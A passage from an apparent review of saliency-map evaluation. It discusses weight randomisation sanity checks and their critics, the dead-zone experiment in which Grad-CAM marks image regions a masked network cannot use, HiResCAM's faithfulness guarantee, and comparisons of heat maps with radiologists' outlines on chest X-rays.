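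Multiplying by the input can also put the picture into the map. The background of an MNIST digit is zero, so any gradient × input map is zero there too, and even random gradients will trace the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect by running integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random after three layers of an Inception network had been randomised, and SSIM was about half as high. On a language model that classifies film reviews, both versions changed after randomisation. They explain that text maps sum many values for each word, so positive and negative values cancel and little of the input's pattern remains. They advise users to compare maps made with and without the multiplication.

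Grad-CAM does the same kind of multiplication, but by the feature maps instead of the input. Where the feature maps are all zero, the Grad-CAM map is zero regardless of the gradients.

### What a failure and a pass mean

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. A map that doesn't change therefore doesn't reflect that learning and is useless for finding faults in a trained network, however well it outlines the object. A change in the map doesn't prove that it reflects what the network has learned.

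A map passes the weight test if it changes when the weights are randomised, which shows only that it depends on the weights. It is easy to construct a useless map that passes. If every Grad-CAM map is flipped left to right, the flipped maps depend on the weights as much as the originals do, and two flipped maps have the same rank correlation as the two originals, because every pixel has moved in the same way in both. But if the network used a cat on the left of the photograph, the flipped map marks the empty wall on the right. A good score is therefore not evidence that a map marks the right place.

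The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weight test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can pass both the weight and label tests and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

A failure is more informative, but interpreting it also requires assuming that the correct maps for the random and trained networks would differ. Both main objections to the tests concern this assumption.

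### The objection from the choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network uses the digit and a random network also responds to it, so a perfectly faithful method could give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same of ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

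They put this in the language of causal inference. The task determines what the trained network has learned and also which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison between trained and random networks. Their remedy is to average over the tasks $t$ to which an image $x$ could belong. With $S(x;M_t)$ for the map of the network trained on task $t$ and $S(x;M')$ for that of the random network, the effect of training on the map is

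$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

They pair the ordinary digit task with an artificial one, in which half the images are missing their bottom half and the network must classify each image as complete or incomplete. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, a complete digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the artificial one with probability 1/3. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps for the trained and random networks is about zero on the ordinary task but clear on the artificial one, so $\Lambda$ isn't zero and the method passes.

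In two further experiments they built images with a distractor. In the first, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. In the second, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77%. In their examples, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label. For the picture pairs, the maps of the random network and of a pretrained network without fine-tuning covered both halves of the image.

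These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, which the 2018 paper had seemed to rule out. The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, neither of which is Grad-CAM. The new criterion is also very lenient, because a method passes if its maps respond to training on any one task, even an unimportant one. Yona and Greenfeld accept this, and conclude that a careful version of the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

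### The objection from noise and preserved features

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between the weight randomisation test and a test that blurs parts of the image. For the blurring test, they used three networks and the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. They replaced the 30 highest-rated regions in each map with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, as did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score as it passes it back through the network. In the weight test, guided backpropagation does worse than those three gradient methods.

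Part of their explanation is that noise scores well. If two maps are unrelated within a window, their covariance is zero and the second factor of SSIM shrinks to

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

If the variances are 50 times as large as $C_2$, the result is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is almost the best possible. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. In the 2018 paper's calibration, noise did score close to zero on all four measures. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a gradient map may change a lot after randomisation partly because it was noisy to begin with. A tester can't tell from the score how much of the change comes from the weights.

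They also argue that when only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers keep their trained filters, so a region those filters don't respond to can't affect any class score, whether the upper layers are trained or random. A faithful map should leave that region blank in both cases. In LRP maps of a VGG-16 network with random upper layers, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were still marked irrelevant, while facial features and the outline of a fish remained visible.

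Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single unit with random weights that receives two groups of equally many activations. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Randomising the upper layers changes the score, but the regions with the strongest activations usually still contribute most to it. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more of this influence. When the team randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so it was correct for the explanation to stay almost the same.

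They did not test Grad-CAM, but the point about blank regions also applies to it. In the worked example with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, the weights were 0.5 and −0.5, and the top-left cell was hottest. Randomising the layers above the feature maps changes these weights but not the maps themselves. If the weights become −0.5 and 0.5, the heat moves to the top-right cell. With 0.5 and 0.5, three of the four cells are warm, and with −0.5 and −0.5 the whole map is blank. The bottom-right cell is blank every time because neither feature map is active there. Some of Grad-CAM's high SSIM in the early steps may legitimately come from such blank regions.

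### What the tests can still do

Binder and colleagues accept the idea behind the tests, that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They object to ranking two methods that have both passed, and recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation had an effect. In 2022 they wrote that people often overestimate the weight test and treat it as the sole criterion. In the milder version published in 2023, they wrote that the test can be overinterpreted if it serves as a primary criterion.

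Used in this limited way, the weight test still counts against guided backpropagation. The argument about preserved features applies while some trained layers remain, but the X-ray pictures were indistinguishable even when every weight was random. Yona and Greenfeld could reply that an untrained network also responds to the outlines of bones. That wouldn't account for the photograph of a cat and a dog, where Selvaraju and colleagues found nearly identical guided backpropagation images for either class. The weights and the image stayed the same and only the class changed, so the choice of task can't explain the match.

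Guided backpropagation's success in the removal test is also less of a contradiction than it seems. Blurring a patch destroys its edges and texture, which most image classifiers need. A method that marks edges will therefore pick patches whose blurring harms classification, even if it takes almost nothing from the network's weights. A plain edge detector would be the obvious control. If it did as well as guided backpropagation, success in the removal test would reflect knowledge of photographs in general, not of this network. Binder and colleagues concede that removal testing is an imperfect criterion.

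Grad-CAM's pass still stands after both disputes, because neither set of experiments included it and neither objection is that its maps are independent of the weights. But the objections make any pass less informative, because a large change in a map might be noise. That is less likely for Grad-CAM's smooth, coarse maps than for the plain gradient.

### Object detectors and later versions

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and name it. They applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each to three detectors, using 15 images for the weight test. They compared the maps using SSIM and also scored them by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map for a random network still covers only the object.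 With guided backpropagation, the total score was 7 for EfficientDet-D0, 5 for SSD and 1 for Faster R-CNN, with higher scores meaning more sensitivity to the weights.

They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. But guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on this detector the method reduces to the plain gradient, as they note. The score of 7 is therefore a score for the plain gradient, which had already passed in 2018. Their verdicts also conflict, because in the results section they count every method as passing the weight test, but in the conclusion they write that only EfficientDet-D0's explanations pass both tests. No method failed the label test, which used an SSD detector for marine debris. They did not include Grad-CAM.

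Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs to the weight test, which appear again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the results over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise in a single map. The other drops the comparison between maps and instead checks whether the map becomes more complex when all the weights are randomised at once, on the reasoning that a trained network should have a simpler explanation than a random one. This deals with the objection about noise, because a map of pure noise is equally complex before and after randomisation. It does not detect the mirror-image map, which is as complex as the original.

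Neither repair has become standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, reports that testers most commonly randomise the whole network, single layers, or a growing set of layers from the top or the bottom, and then measure how similar the new explanation is to the original. There is no agreed threshold for how low the similarity must be to pass. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises every weight and treats an average correlation of 0.278 over 100 images as low. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation, so a map that became its exact negative would count as unchanged. A later section covers such tests on networks that read brain waves.

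*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the randomisation test only as a complementary check. It randomises the last three layers of VGG-16, which leaves all the convolutional filters unchanged. Maps from SplitLRP, one of the paper's own methods, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The unchanged filters would explain some similarity, but hardly maps that stay almost identical.

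In medical imaging, *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, reports that the average size of its importance scores for tissue layers fell significantly after randomisation, and concludes that the scores rely on learned weights. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the average can fall without changing the ranking of the tissue layers, which is what a doctor would read.

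## Images half hidden from the network: maps that mark what it cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but they don't show whether the network used the regions it highlights. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained an image classifier that cannot use the bottom of the picture, and Grad-CAM still highlighted areas there.

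### A classifier with a wall in it

The team started from VGG-16, whose convolutional layers feed three fully connected layers. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every incoming number, so it can weight the top-left cell of a feature map differently from the bottom-right one. They removed the last pooling step, which left 256 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells in front of the first fully connected layer. They then set all the weights from the lower nine rows of cells to zero and kept them at zero throughout training, so only the upper five rows can affect the class scores.

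Nine rows are 64% of the grid, but a much smaller part of the photograph has no influence, because receptive fields overlap. The cells in the fifth row are centred about 72 pixels from the top of a 224-pixel image and respond to pixels as far down as row 170. The remaining 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, can't affect any score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone.

The masked network still classifies images fairly well. On ImageNet, its top prediction is correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% without the mask, and its top five predictions include the correct label 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4%. The team thinks the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the centre.

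The network could not have learned to use any cue in the dead zone, even one that people overlooked, because the only path from there to the score passes through weights fixed at zero. Any highlighting in the dead zone is therefore an error in the map.

To put something worth marking in the dead zone, the team built two sets of 100 images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 pixel rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The seam is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they had ChatGPT and DALL·E 3 produce pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped them so that one animal lay mostly in the dead zone.

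This is a hard test because the class appears in both the upper part of the picture and the strip, so a filter that responds to a fox's ear in one also responds to an ear in the other. Photographs with only grass at the bottom would probably produce less heat there, but the two datasets don't show how much less.

### The heat in the dead zone

For each map $\Lambda$, enlarged to the size of the image, the team computed the share of its strength that lies in the dead zone:

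$$\mu(\Lambda)=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{171:224}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}$$

The subscript selects the pixel rows of the strip, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map would score 0, and a map with the same value at every pixel would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 0.49. The table gives the average scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
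|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, with strongly active cells counting more | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Score-CAM | Score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score when the feature map is switched off | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
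| Opti-CAM | Weights chosen to keep the score of the masked image high | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps, without the class score | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

A map that scores 22.7 has about 23% as much strength in the dead zone as in the rest of the image. So on average Grad-CAM puts most of the map's strength in the part of the image the network could have used, and does clearly better than a uniform map. But the scores vary a lot between images. The figures after the ± are probably standard deviations, in which case a score of 35 would not be unusual.

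Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they do only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so noisy or misleading gradients cannot be the main cause of the failures. The seven failing methods all apply a single weight to the whole of a feature map.

The measure is also rather lenient. The nine ignored rows of cells begin about 80 pixels from the top of the image, so the heat that Grad-CAM draws between there and pixel row 170 also comes from cells with zero weight. $\mu$ doesn't count this heat as an error, because the pixels there can still affect the score through cells higher up.

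### The same fault in an untrained network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small block, and one linear layer that produces the class score. The pooling step shrinks each feature map from $h$ by $w$ cells to $h'$ by $w'$, with $h'$ even. The linear layer gives zero weight to the lower half of each pooled map. Its other weights and the filter values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

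Let $m_{ij}$ be the patch of the image under cell $(i,j)$. If there are more than 20 filters, the average Grad-CAM value at that cell, taken over all the random draws, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the lower half of the image, which has no effect on the score.

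In the proof, Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is an average of random weights, half of them zero, so it is normal with mean 0. Once the filters are fixed, the weighted sum at any cell is also normal with mean 0, and its variance grows with the squares of the activations there. The ReLU then keeps only the positive half of this distribution, whose average is above zero. The condition on $V$ comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which shows that the squared activations add up to at least half their expected total with probability at least $1-20/V$.

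The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states. A cell's position affects the calculation only through $\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$, the overall brightness of its patch, so the average map at initialisation is exactly proportional to patch brightness in both the used and unused halves. The average map is also positive with fewer than 20 filters, because the theorem requires at least 20 only to obtain its particular bound.

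A positive average is a modest result, though, because an active cell is as likely to be negative as positive before the ReLU, so it has about an even chance of being blank in any one random network. The result still matters because the correct value in the lower half is always zero.

The theorem covers networks at initialisation and does not directly apply to trained ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name this restriction as the main limitation of the analysis, though they cite work showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training. The evidence for trained networks comes from the experiment with the dead zone.

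### One weight for a whole feature map

The cause is easiest to see in a network whose last feature maps feed a single fully connected layer. With $w_{ij}^k$ for the weight on cell $(i,j)$ of map $k$, the score for a class is a sum over positions plus a constant:

$$y^c=b+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k$$

The inner sum is the amount that position $(i,j)$ contributes. The gradient of the score at a cell is just the weight $w_{ij}^k$, so multiplying gradients by activations cell by cell recovers these contributions. That is what HiResCAM does:

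$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Grad-CAM averages the weights over each feature map first, and after that no trace remains of which cells they belonged to.

Take one feature map with four positions and no constant:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
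| Weight | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The score is 4 × 1 = 4, and all of it comes from the first position. The four weights average 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the activations. Its map peaks at the second position, where the activation has no effect on the score. If that activation rose from 5 to 50, the score would still be 4, but the rescaled map would show almost nothing at the first position.

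Ablation-CAM gives the same wrong map without a gradient. Switching off the feature map lowers the score from 4 to 0, a fall of 100%, so the weight is again 1. With only one feature map, any method that uses one weight per feature map can only return the activations or a blank map.

Averaging can also make Grad-CAM show evidence against a class as evidence for it. If the weights are instead (6, −2, 0, 0), their average is still 1 and the Grad-CAM map is still (1, 5, 2, 1), but the position with the highest value now lowers the score by 10. HiResCAM's products are (6, −10, 0, 0), and the ReLU leaves (6, 0, 0, 0).

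Grad-CAM fails in the same way, on a larger scale, with the masked VGG-16. The gradients are zero in nine of the fourteen rows, so the average for every feature map is 5/14 of the average over the other five rows. Because this factor is the same for all 256 maps, rescaling the colours removes it, and the finished heat map does not show which rows the network ignores. Grad-CAM colours the second animal wherever the filters with positive weights respond to it.

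### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that, for a network whose last convolutional layer feeds one fully connected layer, HiResCAM highlights all the locations that raise the class score and no others. Their proof is the sum above, in which the network adds HiResCAM's products and a constant $b$ to get the score. The map without its ReLU therefore sums to the score minus $b$, which drops out because it doesn't depend on the feature maps. Draelos and Carin don't consider this a loss, since $b$ is the same for every image and can't explain the prediction for a particular one.

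HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to feature maps instead of pixels. Draelos and Carin argue that it avoids the problem gradient × input had in the randomisation tests, because it never multiplies by the raw image. They are right about the raw image, but HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, multiplies by feature maps, which also contain outlines of objects.

HiResCAM takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, because it needs the same single backward pass and omits one averaging step. Eshghi and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM-style methods as first-line diagnostic tools for their speed and convenience, which HiResCAM shares.

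The guarantee disappears if there are more layers after the feature maps. Suppose two layers with a ReLU between them turn an activation $a$ into the score

$$y=10-\mathrm{ReLU}(10-a)$$

The score rises with $a$ until it reaches 10 and then stays there. At $a=12$ the gradient is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell blank. But setting $a$ to 0 would lower the score from 10 to 0, so the entire score depends on this cell. Draelos and Carin acknowledge this limit and know of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive uses, they recommend either CAM on a network built for it or HiResCAM on a network with one final fully connected layer.

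The masked VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. HiResCAM scored 0.0 in the dead zone because the network's construction makes the gradients there exactly zero, so the score isn't evidence that HiResCAM weights the five remaining rows correctly.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to positions in the feature map, not to pixels. In the masked network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that HiResCAM's enlarged maps are blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% can't influence the score. The pixels between rows 89 and 170 can influence it through the wide receptive fields of cells above them. Grad-CAM makes the opposite error, marking regions that the network can't use.

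A position can also contribute to the class score without affecting the decision. If it adds 4 to the score of every class, the softmax probabilities stay the same, but HiResCAM still highlights that position for every class.

### Networks in which the two methods agree

Now suppose the four weights in the example are all 1. The score is 1 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 9, and both methods correctly return (1, 5, 2, 1). Global average pooling makes the weights equal because it gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical explanations at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in this pooling and one linear layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end this way, but VGG-16 does not, and Selvaraju and colleagues used it for most of their tests of Grad-CAM.

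The two methods agree even if several layers follow the pooling. Those layers receive only the mean of each feature map, $\bar A^k$, so whatever they compute, the gradient at every cell of the map is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \bar A^k}$$

Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) found such a case in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*. They converted malware into images and trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, to identify each program's family. Their network pools its last feature maps and then applies two fully connected layers. In their comparison, the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differed by at most 0.0000003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

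The two methods agree because pooling makes their maps identical at any size, and the tiny remaining difference is about what rounding error would produce. Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute the agreement to the small size of the feature maps, 7 by 7 cells, but that can't be the reason, since the methods disagree completely in an example with four cells. Someone who accepts their explanation might trust Grad-CAM on a network with 7 by 7 maps and no pooling, where it can fail badly.

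The two maps can agree and both be wrong. If two layers follow the pooling, the score can level off as in the example above, and both methods then miss evidence that matters. Pooling does rule out the fault that the wall exposed, because the later layers can't use one part of a feature map without using the rest.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same fault with a different setup. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, with the same class at top left and bottom right. They ran each photograph separately through the convolutional layers of VGG19 or ResNet152 and then through its own final classifier, so the score for the top-left class could depend only on the top-left photograph. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, and computed 2,000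 maps for each method.

Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Rao and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. ResNet152 normally pools over the whole feature map, which would make Grad-CAM exact, but in this test it pools over one quarter. The gradients are then equal within that quarter and zero in the other three, and Grad-CAM applies their average to all four. The problem did not occur with Layer-CAM, a related method that keeps a separate gradient for each cell, or with gradient × input, which at the last convolutional layer amounts to the same calculation as HiResCAM.

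In an ordinary version of the grid test, with four different classes and a connected network, Grad-CAM performed well at the last layer. The filters that respond to the chosen class are mostly inactive in the other three photographs, so applying their weights across the whole grid adds little to the map there. Tests like this, and photographs with a single main object, therefore tend to hide the fault. It shows when something resembling the class appears in a place that the later layers treat differently.

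Pooling at the end of a network also doesn't make maps taken from earlier layers reliable. Rao and colleagues found that, across seven networks, Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly except near the last layer. They attributed this to the early feature maps, which respond to simple patterns anywhere in the image.

### The comparison on natural photographs

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods in networks that had no artificial wall of zero weights and were free to use the whole image. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects in 20 classes, and variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in which an extra convolutional layer and one fully connected layer replaced the usual ending. Without this change, both networks would have pooled their feature maps, and the two methods would have produced identical explanations.

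They measured how far each Grad-CAM map lay from the true contributions, as the square root of the summed squared differences. The average distance was above zero for all 20 classes in both networks, ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, but this is uninformative because the proof makes its map the standard of comparison. It is hard to judge how serious Grad-CAM's distances are, because the measure depends on the number of cells and has no natural scale.

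Draelos and Carin also compared the maps with the outlines of the objects. They turned each map into a region with a sharp edge, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the area inside both the region and the outline divided by the area inside either.

| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |
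| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |

The less faithful method matches the objects slightly better. Draelos and Carin insist that such a score must never be used to test an explanation, since a network may rely on something outside the object. Once a method is known to be faithful, however, they think the score is useful because it shows how much the network relies on the object. Read this way, HiResCAM's low values suggest that both networks rely partly on the background or on other objects. Some of the shortfall may have other causes, since a classifier can recognise a dog from its head alone and a coarse grid can't follow an outline.

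In a blind test, 42 online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 image-class pairs. Five workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 answers. Workers chose the Grad-CAM highlight more often as the bigger one in 16 of the 20 classes, as the one more focused on the object in 18, and as the smoother or rounder one in all 20. For sofas, 80% of the answers about focus favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

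The two maps in each pair explained the same prediction of the same network, and people usually preferred the one that was wrong about which parts of the image contributed. The more plausible map was therefore usually the less faithful one. In one of the paper's examples, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" covers only the plant, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the image also raised the score. A user checking the network for shortcuts would have passed it based on the Grad-CAM map.

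The error can also make a sound network seem to rely on the wrong part of an image. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM suggests that a network based its findings about the lungs on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM marks the lungs. These few selected scans show that the error occurs in medical images, but not how often.

### Smoothness and what it costs

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what a map loses by having the smooth, round highlights people like. They argue that many methods produce a clean picture by explaining, in effect, a smoother substitute for the network. They call the difference between the network's gradients and those of the substitute the explanation gap.

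The substitute usually exists only implicitly, so they estimate the gap from the amount of fine detail in the picture. They break an explanation down into waves across its width and height, and let $S(\omega)$ be the share of its energy in waves of frequency $\omega$. The expected frequency is the average

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega$$

"Frequency" here means how quickly the explanation's colours change across the image, not a frequency band of a recorded signal, such as theta or alpha. Suppose 80% of a map's energy is in waves that repeat twice across the image and 20% is in waves that repeat 50 times. Its expected frequency is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6. Removing the finer waves lowers it to 2.

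The estimated gap is the absolute difference between a method's expected frequency and the plain gradient's. In this example, the gap would be 9.6. Mehrpanah and colleagues averaged this gap over 1,000 images for a small ReLU network trained on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), for ResNet-50, and for ViT-B/16, an image classifier that isn't convolutional.

| Method | Small ReLU network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
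|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Grad-CAM has by far the largest gap on the two ImageNet networks. On the small network, Grad-CAM's gap is slightly smaller than that of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

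Mehrpanah and colleagues also have evidence that at least some of the grain that smoothing removes from plain gradients reflects how abruptly the network responds to small changes in its input. When they trained the small network with a rounded version of the ReLU, which normally has a sharp corner at zero, the expected frequency of its plain gradients fell from 0.390 to 0.202 without any smoothing of the explanation. Grad-CAM's gap fell to 0.025.

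However, the estimated gap has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness, because it compares how much fine detail two pictures contain and ignores where the detail is. Shifting or rotating a picture leaves the measure unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, but this means that a plain gradient map turned upside down would have a gap of zero.

ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's map at the last convolutional layer, before the ReLU, gives the exact contribution of every cell. If Mehrpanah and colleagues used that layer, as is usual, the gap of 0.130 for ResNet-50 comes mostly from the coarse grid and its smooth enlargement. HiResCAM would then produce an identical map and have the same gap.

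## Chest X-rays: comparing the map with a radiologist's outline

In medical imaging, authors often print a heat map to show that a network has found the disease, and some use the map to locate it. Radiologists have outlined several diseases in public collections of chest X-rays, so researchers can measure how closely a map matches an outline. An outline shows where the disease is, whatever the network used, so it doesn't provide a known answer about the network as the dead zone in the previous section did.

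*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight attribution methods in this way. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the work in 2021, with "(Un)Trustworthiness" in the title changed to "Trustworthiness".

### Maps against outlines

The team used 10,675 X-rays with exact outlines of any pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and 14,863 X-rays with boxes drawn around pneumonia. They trained two image classifiers, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, on each collection to report only whether the disease was present. The classifiers did this well, scoring a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than one without it in 89% to 94% of pairs. This percentage is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

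To score a map, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the outline. Suppose the outline covers 5 of 100 pixels, and the ten hottest pixels include four of those five. Recall, the share of the outline's pixels that are hot, is 80%. Precision, the share of the hot pixels that are inside the outline, is 40%. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) combines the two over every possible cut-off for "hot". A random map would score about the share of the picture inside the outline, which is 0.05 here, so scores for small and large lesions aren't comparable.

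As a baseline, they also scored the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images. This average mask is the same for every patient and does not depend on the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues had no such baseline when they compared Grad-CAM with occlusion. As a stronger comparison, they trained a U-Net directly on the outlines and a RetinaNet on the boxes.

The table shows results for the Inception v3 maps, with the AUROC now calculated over pixels instead of patients.

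| Map | Pneumothorax, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUPRC | Pneumothorax, AUROC | Pneumonia, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 | 0.874 | 0.947 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Grad-CAM | No significant difference from average mask | Below average mask | 0.651 | 0.809 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.024 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.608 |

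XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average mask. Grad-CAM came second among the eight methods on pneumonia, but it did worse than the average mask, which shows where pneumonia usually occurs without using the patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM's maps from the trained classifier matched the outlines better than its maps from a randomised copy, so training had added some information about the disease to them.

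Grad-CAM's pneumothorax scores also varied more than any other method's. They averaged 0.651 with a standard deviation of 0.277, so many X-rays probably scored below 0.5, meaning the map was hotter outside the outline than inside it.

Averaging the gradients probably did not cause the low scores. Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 normally end in global average pooling, which makes the averaging harmless, and the team describes replacing only the final layer. If the pooling stayed, the low scores must come from the coarse grid, the wide receptive field of each cell, or classifiers that used something outside the outlines.

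The coarse grid alone could explain much of why scores were lower for pneumothorax than for pneumonia. The last feature maps had 10 by 10 cells, and a pneumothorax is often a thin strip along the edge of the lung. If the strip is a third as wide as a cell, a map that highlights exactly the right cells still has a precision of only about a third. Pneumonia was marked with boxes, which a coarse map can match more closely, and this helps to explain its higher scores.

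### What a second radiologist would score

Even experts' outlines don't match perfectly, so a second comparison included a human benchmark. It used 668 test images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others then marked the same images independently to provide the benchmark. The classifiers were DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the attribution methods included Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion.

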